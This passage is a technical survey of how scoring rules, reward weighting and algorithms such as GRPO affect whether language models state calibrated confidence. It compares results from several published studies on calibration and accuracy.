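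Repeated research changes the answer. For example, if earlier evidence has moved the agent's belief from 50% to 80%, another observation might move it to 78% or 82%. Neither would change which side the agent names, so the V-shaped rule gives it no reason to make the observation. The quadratic score still gives a small reward of 0.0004 for making it.

### What carries over to model training

The V-shaped rule for a prior of 50% creates the same incentives as the right-or-wrong reward on a question with two equally likely options. In both cases the model earns 1 for choosing correctly, and its expected reward under the best policy is the larger of p and 1 − p. The floored Brier score in the earlier example has the same maximum expected reward. These rewards give the model a strong incentive to find the answer but none to report how likely that answer is to be right.

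This may partly explain why right-or-wrong rewards work well for teaching models to solve problems. But the economic result is about an agent that already knows how to do research and weighs the effort it takes. A model in training has to learn how to reason or search, and nothing discourages extra reasoning unless the reward penalizes it. The result therefore doesn't show that a V-shaped reward trains better reasoning than the Brier score.

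Ye and colleagues divide a model's shortfall in event forecasting into an information gap, which comes from missing evidence, and a reporting gap, which comes from stating the wrong probabilities given the evidence it found. They used the Brier score to train GLM-4.5-Air to search a news archive and make forecasts. Accuracy on 230 new events rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2 for events with several outcomes, fell from 0.731 to 0.626.

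To find the source of the gain, the researchers gave evidence collected by one version of the model to the other. They found that both the evidence and the reporting had improved. A smooth proper score can therefore encourage a model to gather information while still reporting fine-grained probabilities.

The legal reason for limited liability doesn't apply to training. A model has no money to lose and can't refuse a contract, so trainers can use negative rewards. They impose bounds for other reasons, such as avoiding infinite values and keeping updates stable, and can do both by clipping the reported confidence or choosing a score that is already bounded.

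Risk aversion can also lead people to misreport their confidence. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe an analyst who believes that a project has a 75% chance of success and receives 100(1 − (q − c)²), where q is the reported probability and c is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. An honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 50% earns 75 either way, which a sufficiently cautious analyst prefers.

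Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, so the model is not risk-averse in this way. But a trainer can create the same effect by transforming a proper score before using it. If the reward is the square root of the analyst's payment, for example, the best report at p = 75% is about 69%. A floor has the opposite effect, acting like a taste for risk and pushing reports towards certainty. For people, Liu and Saona cite the known remedy of applying the inverse of the person's utility function to the payments. In training, it is simpler to leave the proper score untransformed.

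Training may not reach the report that the theory identifies as best. Under the log score floored at ε = 0.01, a model with p = 98% gets the highest expected reward by reporting 100%, but reporting 99% is worse than reporting 98%. Small increases from 98% would therefore lower its expected reward, although training could still reach 100% directly if the model sometimes writes "100%".

The gain from false certainty is also small when ε is small, because it averages at most about ε per question for an answer that is either right or wrong. Ye and colleagues used ε = 0.001, which limits the gain to about 0.001 on a scale almost seven units long, so random variation between samples could easily hide it. In the example above, where the Brier score is floored at 0, false certainty gains 0.25 at p = 70% on a scale only one unit long.

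## How the shape of a bounded score steers errors

Two scores can both make honest reporting the best strategy and still produce different errors after training, because they penalize the same misstatement by different amounts. A designer can set these penalties by choosing the decisions in which a wrong report should lose the most reward.

### Building a score from thresholds

The bounded reward for answering or abstaining at a threshold t was 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Since stating t in the prompt had not made the model adjust its caution, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* has the model state a confidence q instead. The trainer then averages the rewards the model would have earned at every threshold, treating it as answering when t is below q and abstaining when t is above q. If all thresholds between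 0 and 1 count equally, a right answer earns

q + ∫ (2t − 1) dt = q + (q − q²) = 1 − (1 − q)²,

where the integral runs from q to 1. A wrong answer earns −q + (q − q²) = −q². This is the reward for correctness minus the Brier score, the same formula that Damani and colleagues used.

A trainer can also give some thresholds more weight than others. A large weight w(t) near t = 0.9 suits users who want an answer only if it is about 90% likely to be right, and it makes misstatements around 90% expensive. If the weight is proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)) between ε and 1 − ε, and zero outside that range, the average reward is

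ln(q/ε)/L for a right answer and ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε))/L for a wrong one,

with L = ln((1 − ε)/ε) and q clipped to between ε and 1 − ε. This is a log score with clipped reports, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The clipping comes from the weights, since thresholds below ε or above 1 − ε don't count. With ε = 0.01, the weight is more than double the uniform one at t = 0.95 and less than half of it at t = 0.5.

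Whether a weighting counts as uniform depends on the reward being averaged. If abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), weighting all thresholds t equally gives a score of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, which has no lower limit. This score, which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid, differs from the Brier version because the bounded reward reduces the stakes at high thresholds.

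### What a misstatement costs

Tan and colleagues define the miscalibration penalty as the expected reward a model loses by stating q when its actual chance of being right is p. The threshold construction gives a simple formula for it. At threshold t, answering earns 2(p − t) more on average than abstaining. A false report changes the decision only at thresholds between p and q, so the penalty is

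2 ∫ |t − p| w(t) dt,

taken over the thresholds between p and q. It is never negative, so honesty is optimal whatever the weights. With uniform weights it equals (q − p)².

Overstating confidence changes decisions at thresholds above p, and understating it changes decisions at thresholds below p. The penalty for overstatement is therefore smaller than the penalty for an equal understatement if w falls as t rises, and larger if w rises with t.

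The table shows this for six of the rewards that Tan and colleagues tested, ordered from those they expect to produce overconfidence to those they expect to produce underconfidence. In each, a right answer at full confidence earns 1 and a wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0. The last two columns give the miscalibration penalty when p = 70%.

| Reward | Weight proportional to | Reward for a wrong answer at 100% | Penalty for stating 50% | Penalty for stating 90% |
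| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right-or-wrong | all weight at t = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 1/(t + 0.001) | −0.17 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 1/(t + 0.25) | −0.59 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Correctness minus Brier | uniform | −1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 1/(1.25 − t) | −1.69 | 0.049 | 0.081 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 1/(1 − t) | no limit | 0.047 | 0.130 |

For every reward except the right-or-wrong one, the honest 70% is the only best report. Ranking the rewards by their largest possible loss gives the same order, so in this family a tighter bound goes with a smaller penalty for overstatement.

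### Which way an imperfect model errs

Under a proper score, expected reward is linear in p, the model's chance of being right, so a model that considers 60% and 80% equally likely values of p does best by stating 70%, whatever the weights. Uncertainty about p is therefore not by itself a reason to err on the side with the smaller penalty, although Tan and colleagues suggest that it is.

The weights do matter if the model's reports miss their target. Suppose each report lands 10 percentage points above or below its target, with equal probability. When p is 70%, the best target is 71% under Overconfidence-4, 70% under the Brier version and 67% under the hybrid.

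The weights also affect how strongly training corrects an existing error, since the slope of the expected reward with respect to q is 2w(q)(p − q). For a model that states 95% and is right half the time, the slope is −0.08 under Overconfidence-1000, −0.9 under the Brier version and −9 under the hybrid. Many models are overconfident before this training starts, and a score with little weight at high thresholds can leave them that way because training ends before the correction is complete.

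### The ordering tested on three models

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) on two mathematics datasets, BigMath and the harder DeepMath, and on two versions of HotpotQA, which asks questions about supplied texts. In the modified version, they removed two of the texts at random, so the remaining texts lacked the information needed to answer some questions. They also trained Qwen 3 (4B) on DeepMath and modified HotpotQA, and Gemma 4 (E2B) on modified HotpotQA. Under all eight rewards, a right answer scores at least as high as a wrong one given with the same confidence, which removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

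The table gives average stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Reward | Qwen 2.5, BigMath | Qwen 2.5, DeepMath | Qwen 2.5, HotpotQA | Qwen 2.5, modified HotpotQA | Qwen 3, modified HotpotQA | Gemma 4, modified HotpotQA | Qwen 3, DeepMath |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right-or-wrong | 32 | 57 | 33 | 55 | 38 | 59 | 45 |
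| Overconfidence-1000 | 18 | 8 | 33 | 23 | 33 | 39 | 10 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 4 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 2 | −3 | 16 | 12 | 14 | 9 | 27 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 2 | −1 | 12 | 6 | 15 | −6 | 6 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 14 | 9 | 35 |
| Underconfidence-4 | −4 | −4 | 11 | 6 | 16 | 2 | 7 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 1 | −3 | 11 | 5 | 18 | 2 | 6 |

The first six settings support the ordering at the overconfident end. The right-or-wrong reward gave the most overconfidence in all of them, and Overconfidence-1000 came second or close to first. The results show little trend from the Brier version to the hybrid. Each reward has only one result per setting, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

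The results also don't show that the asymmetric penalty caused the overconfidence. Overconfidence-1000 penalizes overstatement slightly less than understatement, but its penalties in the example are only a tenth to a seventh as large as the Brier version's. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen 2.5 was overconfident by about 70 points on BigMath, so a weak penalty in both directions could have produced the same result. A better test would scale the scores so that their penalties are equally large overall and vary only the asymmetry.

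The Brier version and the hybrid differ in their bounds as well as their weights. Tan and colleagues convert the whole-number confidence into a probability that never exceeds about 99.5%, so the hybrid's worst reward in practice was about −4.3, compared with −1 for the Brier version. Yet average overconfidence differed by less than 3 points in every setting except Gemma 4, where it differed by 8. In these experiments, allowing a much larger loss for confident errors made little consistent difference when the reward already penalized overstatement substantially.

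Qwen 3 on DeepMath is the exception to the ordering. Underconfidence-1 left it overconfident by 35 points, more than any other reward did except right-or-wrong. Tan and colleagues attribute this to responses in an invalid format, which lowered accuracy. The figures fit that explanation, because the four most overconfident models were also the four least accurate, with 45% to 61% of answers right. The other four got 70% to 74% right.

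Scores at the underconfident end can also lower accuracy. When Qwen 2.5 was trained on DeepMath, its accuracy was 42.4% with the right-or-wrong reward, 40.6% with the Brier version, 39.2% with Underconfidence-4 and 26.4% with the hybrid. On the other three datasets, the hybrid's accuracy was within 2 points of the right-or-wrong reward's.

One possible reason is that the hybrid gives little extra reward for solving a hard problem. The model got about 16% of the DeepMath problems right before reinforcement learning. If it states 16% confidence, a right answer earns 0.17 more than a wrong one under the hybrid, compared with 0.32 more under the Brier version and 1 more under the right-or-wrong reward. The model may therefore have learned to state low confidence before it learned to solve the problems. This can't be the full explanation, because accuracy on BigMath started at 25%, which is also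 low, and showed no such drop.

Even a symmetric penalty can leave large calibration errors. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score as a supervised loss on the tokens for 0 to 100%, weighting each token's squared error by the probability the model gives that token. Because the expected penalty depends only on a token's distance from p, the best token is the one nearest to p. They trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on new questions from the same dataset. ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B.

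### Uniform and edge-weighted scores compared

In the study of threshold averages, researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with both the uniform score and the clipped log score, which gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. They also tested using the PPO critic's prediction at the last token of the response as the confidence, which doesn't require the model to state a number. When the reward is 1 or 0, the critic's squared error is the Brier score, so its best prediction is the probability that the answer is right.

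The table gives a smoothed version of ECE on two years of the AIME competition and on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems. The last two columns are also for BeyondAIME.

| Source of confidence | ECE, AIME 2024 | ECE, AIME 2025 | ECE, BeyondAIME | AUROC | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated, starting model | 0.330 | 0.450 | 0.632 | 0.715 | 29.1% |
| Stated, right-or-wrong reward | 0.223 | 0.301 | 0.560 | 0.786 | 36.1% |
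| Stated, uniform score | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.177 | 0.902 | 39.5% |
| Stated, edge-weighted score | 0.075 | 0.084 | 0.174 | 0.854 | 36.4% |
| PPO critic | 0.070 | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.881 | 38.7% |

Both scores made stated confidence far more accurate than the right-or-wrong reward did, without reducing accuracy on BeyondAIME. The critic did as well or better on two of the three tests. A right-or-wrong reward can therefore train a critic that predicts success with good calibration while the model's own statements remain overconfident.

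The uniform score gave the better AUROC on all three tests, but the edge-weighted score did better on the researchers' main measure of hallucination. That measure is the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all abstention thresholds, relative to the ratio when the model answers everything. On BeyondAIME the ratio rose by a factor of about 3.0 with the edge-weighted score, 2.2 with the uniform score, 3.3 with the critic and only 1.1 with the right-or-wrong reward.

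This measure doesn't necessarily favour honest confidence. A model that states a confidence of q answers at a fraction q of the thresholds, so the improvement equals its average confidence in right answers divided by its average confidence in wrong ones. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 30% chance. Honest reports improve the ratio by a factor of 2, but stating 0% for the weaker half improves it by a factor of 6. The edge-weighted model's advantage could therefore come partly from understating its confidence in doubtful answers.

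The researchers also changed the training algorithm, using PPO for the uniform score and GRPO for the edge-weighted one, because GRPO was more stable with that reward. Differences between the two models could come from the score's weighting, the algorithm or both.

### Confidence in single steps and in other subjects

A score for the whole response can hide errors in its parts. The researchers had the model state its confidence in each step of a solution, combined these confidences into one number, and applied the uniform score to that number. When they combined them by multiplying, ten steps at 80% each gave 11%, which may be appropriate for a wrong solution even though 80% is too high for many of its steps. If they took the minimum instead, the model would have to give at least one step a confidence of 11% to get the same result. On BeyondAIME, multiplying gave the lower calibration error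 for whole responses (0.166 against 0.220), while taking the minimum gave the lower error for single steps (0.258 against 0.311).

The critic was unsuitable for scoring single steps because it predicts whether the final answer will be right. In the researchers' examples, its prediction fell when the model detected a contradiction, not at the earlier step that contained the mistake.

The researchers then tested the mathematics-trained models on the factual questions of SimpleQA. Training with the uniform score lowered the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.821 to 0.459 and raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70. But the model got only 5.8% of the questions right, so an error of 0.459 suggests that its average stated confidence was still around 50%. It had become better at separating better answers from worse ones in a new subject, but it still overestimated how often it was right. The critic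 had a higher calibration error, at 0.665, but a slightly higher AUROC, at 0.73. They did not report a SimpleQA result for the edge-weighted score.

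## How the training algorithm alters the incentive

Under a proper score, a model earns the highest average score by reporting its true confidence. But the training algorithm converts each score into an advantage before updating the model's weights, and the advantage determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces the response. GRPO, which many experiments on stated confidence use, usually divides by the spread of the rewards when it computes the advantage. This division can give the model an incentive to report certainty instead of its true confidence.

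### From a score to an update

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. GRPO has the model forecast it several times, scores every forecast against the same outcome, and compares the forecasts within this group. If the group's four forecasts are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, their rewards under the negative Brier score are −0.16, −0.09, −0.04 and −0.01 if the event happens, and −0.36, −0.49, −0.64 and −0.81 if it doesn't.

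GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. It then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it doesn't. The table shows the advantages before the division and the averages before and after it.

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average before dividing | Average after dividing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
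| 60% | −0.085 | 0.215 | 0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.015 | 0.085 | 0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | 0.035 | −0.065 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | 0.38 |

Before GRPO divides the advantages, the honest forecast of 70% has the highest average advantage. After the division, a forecast of 90% has the highest, and the honest forecast's average advantage is slightly below zero, so training makes the honest forecast less likely. A forecast of 90% loses heavily when the event doesn't happen, but GRPO divides that loss by a number three times as large as the number it divides the gain by.

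Subtracting the group's mean reward does not distort the calibration incentive. Each forecast's reward is included in its own group's mean, so the subtraction multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that the direction of the average update stays the same.

### The tilted target

Write S(q, yes) and S(q, no) for the score of a report q under each outcome, μ for the model's mean score under that outcome, and σ for the standard deviation. In a large group, the average advantage of q is approximately

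p (S(q, yes) − μ_yes)/σ_yes + (1 − p)(S(q, no) − μ_no)/σ_no.

The means don't depend on q, so they don't affect which report is best. What remains is an expected score in which "yes" has weight p/σ_yes and "no" has weight (1 − p)/σ_no. Since the score is proper, the best report equals the weight on "yes" as a share of the total:

p̃ = (p/σ_yes) / (p/σ_yes + (1 − p)/σ_no).

If the true chance is 70% and the spread under "no" is three times the spread under "yes", the tilted target is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3/3) = 87.5%.

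The spreads differ because a confident forecaster has more at stake when wrong. Under any smooth proper score, a small change in q changes the score in proportion to 1 − q if the event happens and to q if it doesn't. When the model's forecasts cluster around q, the ratio σ_no/σ_yes is therefore about q/(1 − q), and

p̃/(1 − p̃) = p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q).

If a model honestly reports 70%, the target odds are (7/3)² ≈ 5.4, which is a probability of 84%. Once its reports reach 84%, the target moves to 93%, and then to 97%. When p is above 50%, the target stays above the current report, so training ends at the highest report available, or at the lowest when p is below 50%. The optimum is the same as for a yes-or-no forecast rewarded only for being right or wrong, even though the score here is proper.

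The ratio q/(1 − q) is the same for the Brier score and the log score, so bounding the score neither causes nor prevents the tilt. The tilt is weakest early in training if the model's reports cover the whole scale evenly, because the two spreads are then equal.

The derivation also assumes that every response in the group is scored against the same outcome. When a model states confidence in its own answers, one group can contain both right and wrong answers, and GRPO divides all their rewards by the same number. In a large mixed group, this division changes the size of the update but not which confidence is best to report. It distorts the incentive again when all attempts at a question give the same answer, since they are then all right or all wrong.

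With a right-or-wrong reward, the optimum is already certainty, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards only makes the model reach it faster. If a fraction a of the model's attempts name appendicitis and the rest name a kidney stone, the standard deviation is √(a(1 − a)) whichever condition the patient has. Dividing by it doubles the update at a = 50% and multiplies it by ten at a = 99%. In a group of eight attempts, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.33, so the division can multiply the update by at most about three.

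*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the division does not remove another bias that comes from small groups. Groups whose answers all receive the same reward produce no update, and the remaining groups make hard questions look easier than they are and easy questions look harder.

### Overconfidence from the division alone

Bereket and Leskovec tested the division in August 2025, using a log score on outcomes that involve chance. Their first experiment used a minimal model that outputs one of 99 probabilities, from 1% to 99%. It received 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own randomly drawn rate of "yes". In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly change a particular pattern of activity in human cells, and laboratory results provided the outcomes.

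The experiments compared PPO, GRPO with and without the division, and RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group without dividing.

| Training | ECE, synthetic questions | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
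| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

On the synthetic questions, the model trained with GRPO ended up forecasting the lowest available probability for every category with a rate below 50% and the highest for every category with a rate above 50%, as the tilted target predicts. If rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, such forecasts have an ECE of about 0.24, which matches the result. Accuracy hardly changed because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls.

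All the runs had the same limits on the stated probability, and therefore the same bound on the log score, so the bound can't explain the difference. However, the gene result shows GRPO at its worst. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated the other three methods at the checkpoint with the best validation reward. They evaluated GRPO at the same late point, although its validation reward had started to fall early in training.

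They also tested whether PPO's clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability, affects calibration. In the synthetic experiment, they made either one update per batch of responses, where the clip has no effect, or ten, with a limit of 0.2 or 0.001. GRPO's ECE was 0.239 in all three versions. Without the division, ECE was 0.002 with one update and 0.005 with ten at either limit.

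Clipping the updates therefore produced no noticeable bias in this setting. The experiment limited increases and decreases equally, but some trainers allow larger increases. Ye and colleagues, for example, set the limits at 0.28 for increases and 0.20 for decreases.

### Forecasts with more than two outcomes

*AlphaBet* (Ye et al., October 2026) extends the analysis to any number of outcomes. The target for outcome k is proportional to its true probability divided by σ_k, the spread of scores when k happens. It equals the true probability only if all the spreads are equal. The tiny constant that GRPO adds to the spread to avoid dividing by zero makes almost no difference.

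The tilt provably sharpens a forecast when likelier outcomes have smaller spreads. Otherwise it can flatten the forecast or move probability between outcomes. For example, three outcomes might have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, with a spread twice as large under the first as under the other two. Dividing each chance by its relative spread gives weights of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20. Scaled to sum to 100%, the targets are 33%, 40% and 27%, so the second outcome now has the highest forecast probability.

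Under the log score, training can leave an underestimate of the first outcome's probability uncorrected if the model's reports cluster around 33% for that outcome, differ mainly in that number, and divide the remaining probability among the other outcomes in the right proportions. This is because the reports already match the tilted target.

Ye and colleagues measured the effect in practice by training their news-searching forecaster once with each combination of reward and normalisation. The table gives the results after 39 training steps on 3,188 forecasts. Lower Brier scores and log scores closer to zero are better.

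| Reward in training | Division by the spread | Brier score | Log score | Unusable forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier | yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | no | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log, with a floor | yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log, with a floor | no | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Unusable forecasts get the worst possible score, which inflates the difference under the Brier reward. Without them, the two Brier averages are about 0.71 and 0.67, so roughly half of that difference comes from faulty output rather than bad probabilities. Faulty output accounts for almost none of the difference under the log reward. The model trained with the log reward and the division did about as badly as a forecaster who gives every outcome the same probability (0.771).

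When Ye and colleagues compared only usable forecasts, the division significantly worsened both scores but didn't significantly change how often the outcome rated most likely was correct. Most of the damage was to reliability, the part of the Brier score that measures calibration. Forecasts were also more confident with the division, so the tilt sharpened them in these runs. The significance tests account for variation between questions but not between training runs.

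The theory fits these experiments only loosely because it assumes that every forecast in a group uses the same evidence, but each attempt in training ran its own searches.

### Confidence values that the model rarely tries

Removing the division restores the right average update, but a model still learns only from the confidence values it samples, and their range can be narrow. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) reports that, before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B stated confidence below 50% in under 5% of their responses to mathematics problems. They also stated high confidence for most of their wrong answers.

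The consequence follows from the gradient. If the model states confidence level i with probability πᵢ, and that level earns uᵢ on average, the update to the level's logit (the number the network converts into a probability) is

πᵢ(uᵢ − ū),

where ū is the average over all levels. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model says 95% in 98% of its attempts and 40% in the other 2%. Under the Brier score, the honest level earns 0.30 more than the other, but its update is only 0.006. If the model used both levels equally often, the update would be 0.076, nearly 13 times as large. And in 85% of groups of eight, no attempt would state 40% at all, so there would be nothing to reinforce.

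When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward (correctness minus the Brier score), ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. The model kept using only a few confidence values per question. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. For each question, it samples 50 responses and replaces the confidence in each with the average of the share of the 50 that are right and a score for that response, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then selects the same number of responses at each confidence value. The model learns to imitate the confidence in all the selected responses, but the reasoning only in the right ones.

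The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight mathematics tests and eight tests in other subjects.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.344 | 0.469 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Correctness minus Brier only | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then correctness minus Brier | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

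CalibSFT also lowered ECE and raised AUROC with four other confidence rewards, and average accuracy rose by more than a percentage point. The gain may not come only from wider exploration, since the fine-tuning also directly teaches the model roughly the right confidence. Fine-tuning alone matched the Brier reward's ECE on mathematics.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the written confidence number with a differentiable output, so training doesn't need to sample confidence values. Training can then follow the gradient of the Brier score to raise or lower the confidence, even if the model has never stated a better value.

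### One reward or two

Researchers disagree about whether a single reward should cover both accuracy and confidence. The two goals are compatible at the optimum when the reward is correctness minus the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, the reward averages p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that answer's actual chance of being right.

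They can still interfere during training, because GRPO gives the whole response a single advantage. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are right, but seven state 90% confidence and one states 100%. The rewards are 0.99 and 1. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the last attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and the others have −0.38. A right-or-wrong reward would produce the same advantages if only the last attempt were right. Training therefore strongly reinforces the last attempt's reasoning, even though all eight attempts reached the same answer.

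In March 2026, Ma and colleagues published decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), which separates the two rewards. The model writes its answer and then its confidence. The advantage for correctness applies only to the reasoning and answer, and a second advantage applies only to the confidence number. In the example, the reasoning would receive no update. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) points out that the separation is incomplete because both updates change the same network.

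The theoretical argument is that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration when a model is overconfident. If more confident responses are right more often, reinforcing right responses raises average confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. However, the proof treats accuracy as fixed when it computes the calibration update, although higher accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. The proof also concerns only the direction of a single update and doesn't show that the combined reward has the wrong optimum.

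Experiments on accuracy have had mixed results. In October 2026, Lee and Lee ran a similar comparison in *RL-ARC*, using their own combined reward. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics. The first row is from Ma and colleagues, the second from the CalibSFT study, and the rest from Lee and Lee.

| Model and tests | Right-or-wrong reward | Correctness minus Brier | DCPO | RL-ARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
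| Qwen3-8B, five tests | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% | – |
| Qwen3-8B, eight tests | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% | – |
| Qwen3-8B, six tests | 66.6% | 66.0% | – | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, six tests | 56.9% | 54.8% | – | 56.5% |
| Llama-8B, six tests | 59.5% | 52.1% | – | 56.7% |

Damani and colleagues had found that the Brier term caused almost no loss of accuracy, and the second and third rows show the same. The loss in the first row is also smaller than it looks, because when the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had to state its confidence too, its accuracy was 57.4%, less than a point above the Brier version. In that comparison, the Brier version did better on three of the five tests and worse on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, which have only 30 problems each. DCPO still scored higher than both. The loss for Llama-8B is much larger, so the size of the loss appears to depend on the model.

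*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* used a reward algebraically identical to correctness minus the Brier score and reduced overconfident errors without lowering accuracy. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trained for both accuracy and calibration by changing how GRPO computes the advantage, and it matched or exceeded ordinary GRPO's accuracy.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) found that GRPO with a Brier term left Llama-3.1-8B poorly calibrated on long factual answers, even with larger groups. One suggested reason is that correct claims become so common during training that high confidence nearly always increases the reward. Training confidence separately with DPO worked much better.

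Another problem with DCPO is that its confidence reward isn't proper. The reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which is the average of the response's correctness and the group's accuracy. Suppose the model gets a question right 70% of the time and can't tell which attempts are right. The target is then 85% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones. The model's best report is 85%, which gives an average error of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, compared with 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.21 for stating 70%.

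The absolute difference causes the problem. With the same targets, squared error is lowest at their average, 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 35% = 70%. CalibSFT uses the same mixture, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* proves that this mixture keeps the honest report optimal for each question under any strictly proper score. But if the model can partly tell its right attempts from its wrong ones, the mixture moves its best report towards its average accuracy on the question.

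DCPO's measured calibration doesn't follow this theory closely. Honest reporting is optimal when the target is group accuracy alone, but that version had an average ECE of 0.209. The version trained on the response's own correctness alone had a lower ECE, 0.138, even though its best report is always 0% or 100%. A mixture of the two targets had the lowest, 0.128. The group-only version was the best calibrated on MATH-500 (0.038), but its ECE on AIME 2025 was 0.433, against 0.130 for the mixture. It may have learned how often it succeeds on typical problems without learning to recognise its own errors on hard ones.

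DCPO without the separation had an ECE of 0.258 and an accuracy of 57.3%. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence for separate rewards. But correctness minus the Brier score is also a combined reward, and training with it in the same study gave an ECE of 0.139, so combining the rewards can't by itself explain the poor calibration.

RL-ARC keeps a single reward but has the model report two numbers, its confidence q in its answer and its confidence r in its reasoning. The reward is correctness minus the Brier score, minus a further penalty of λ₁(q − r)² for a right answer or λ₂r² for a wrong one. RL-ARC recovered much of the lost accuracy in two of the three models, which suggests that a combined reward needn't reduce accuracy as much as the plain Brier version sometimes does. On tests in other subjects, it lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.20 to 0.16.

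The extra penalties make the reward improper when both are active. The second penalty pushes r down, and the first then pulls q down towards r. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the answer confidence that maximizes expected reward is p/(1 + p(1 − p)), which is 58% when the true chance is 70%. With either penalty alone, it matches the true chance of 70%. In the ablation on other subjects, using only the penalty for wrong answers gave an ECE of 0.15, slightly better than using both penalties. Using only the penalty for right answers gave an ECE of 0.21 but the highest accuracy.
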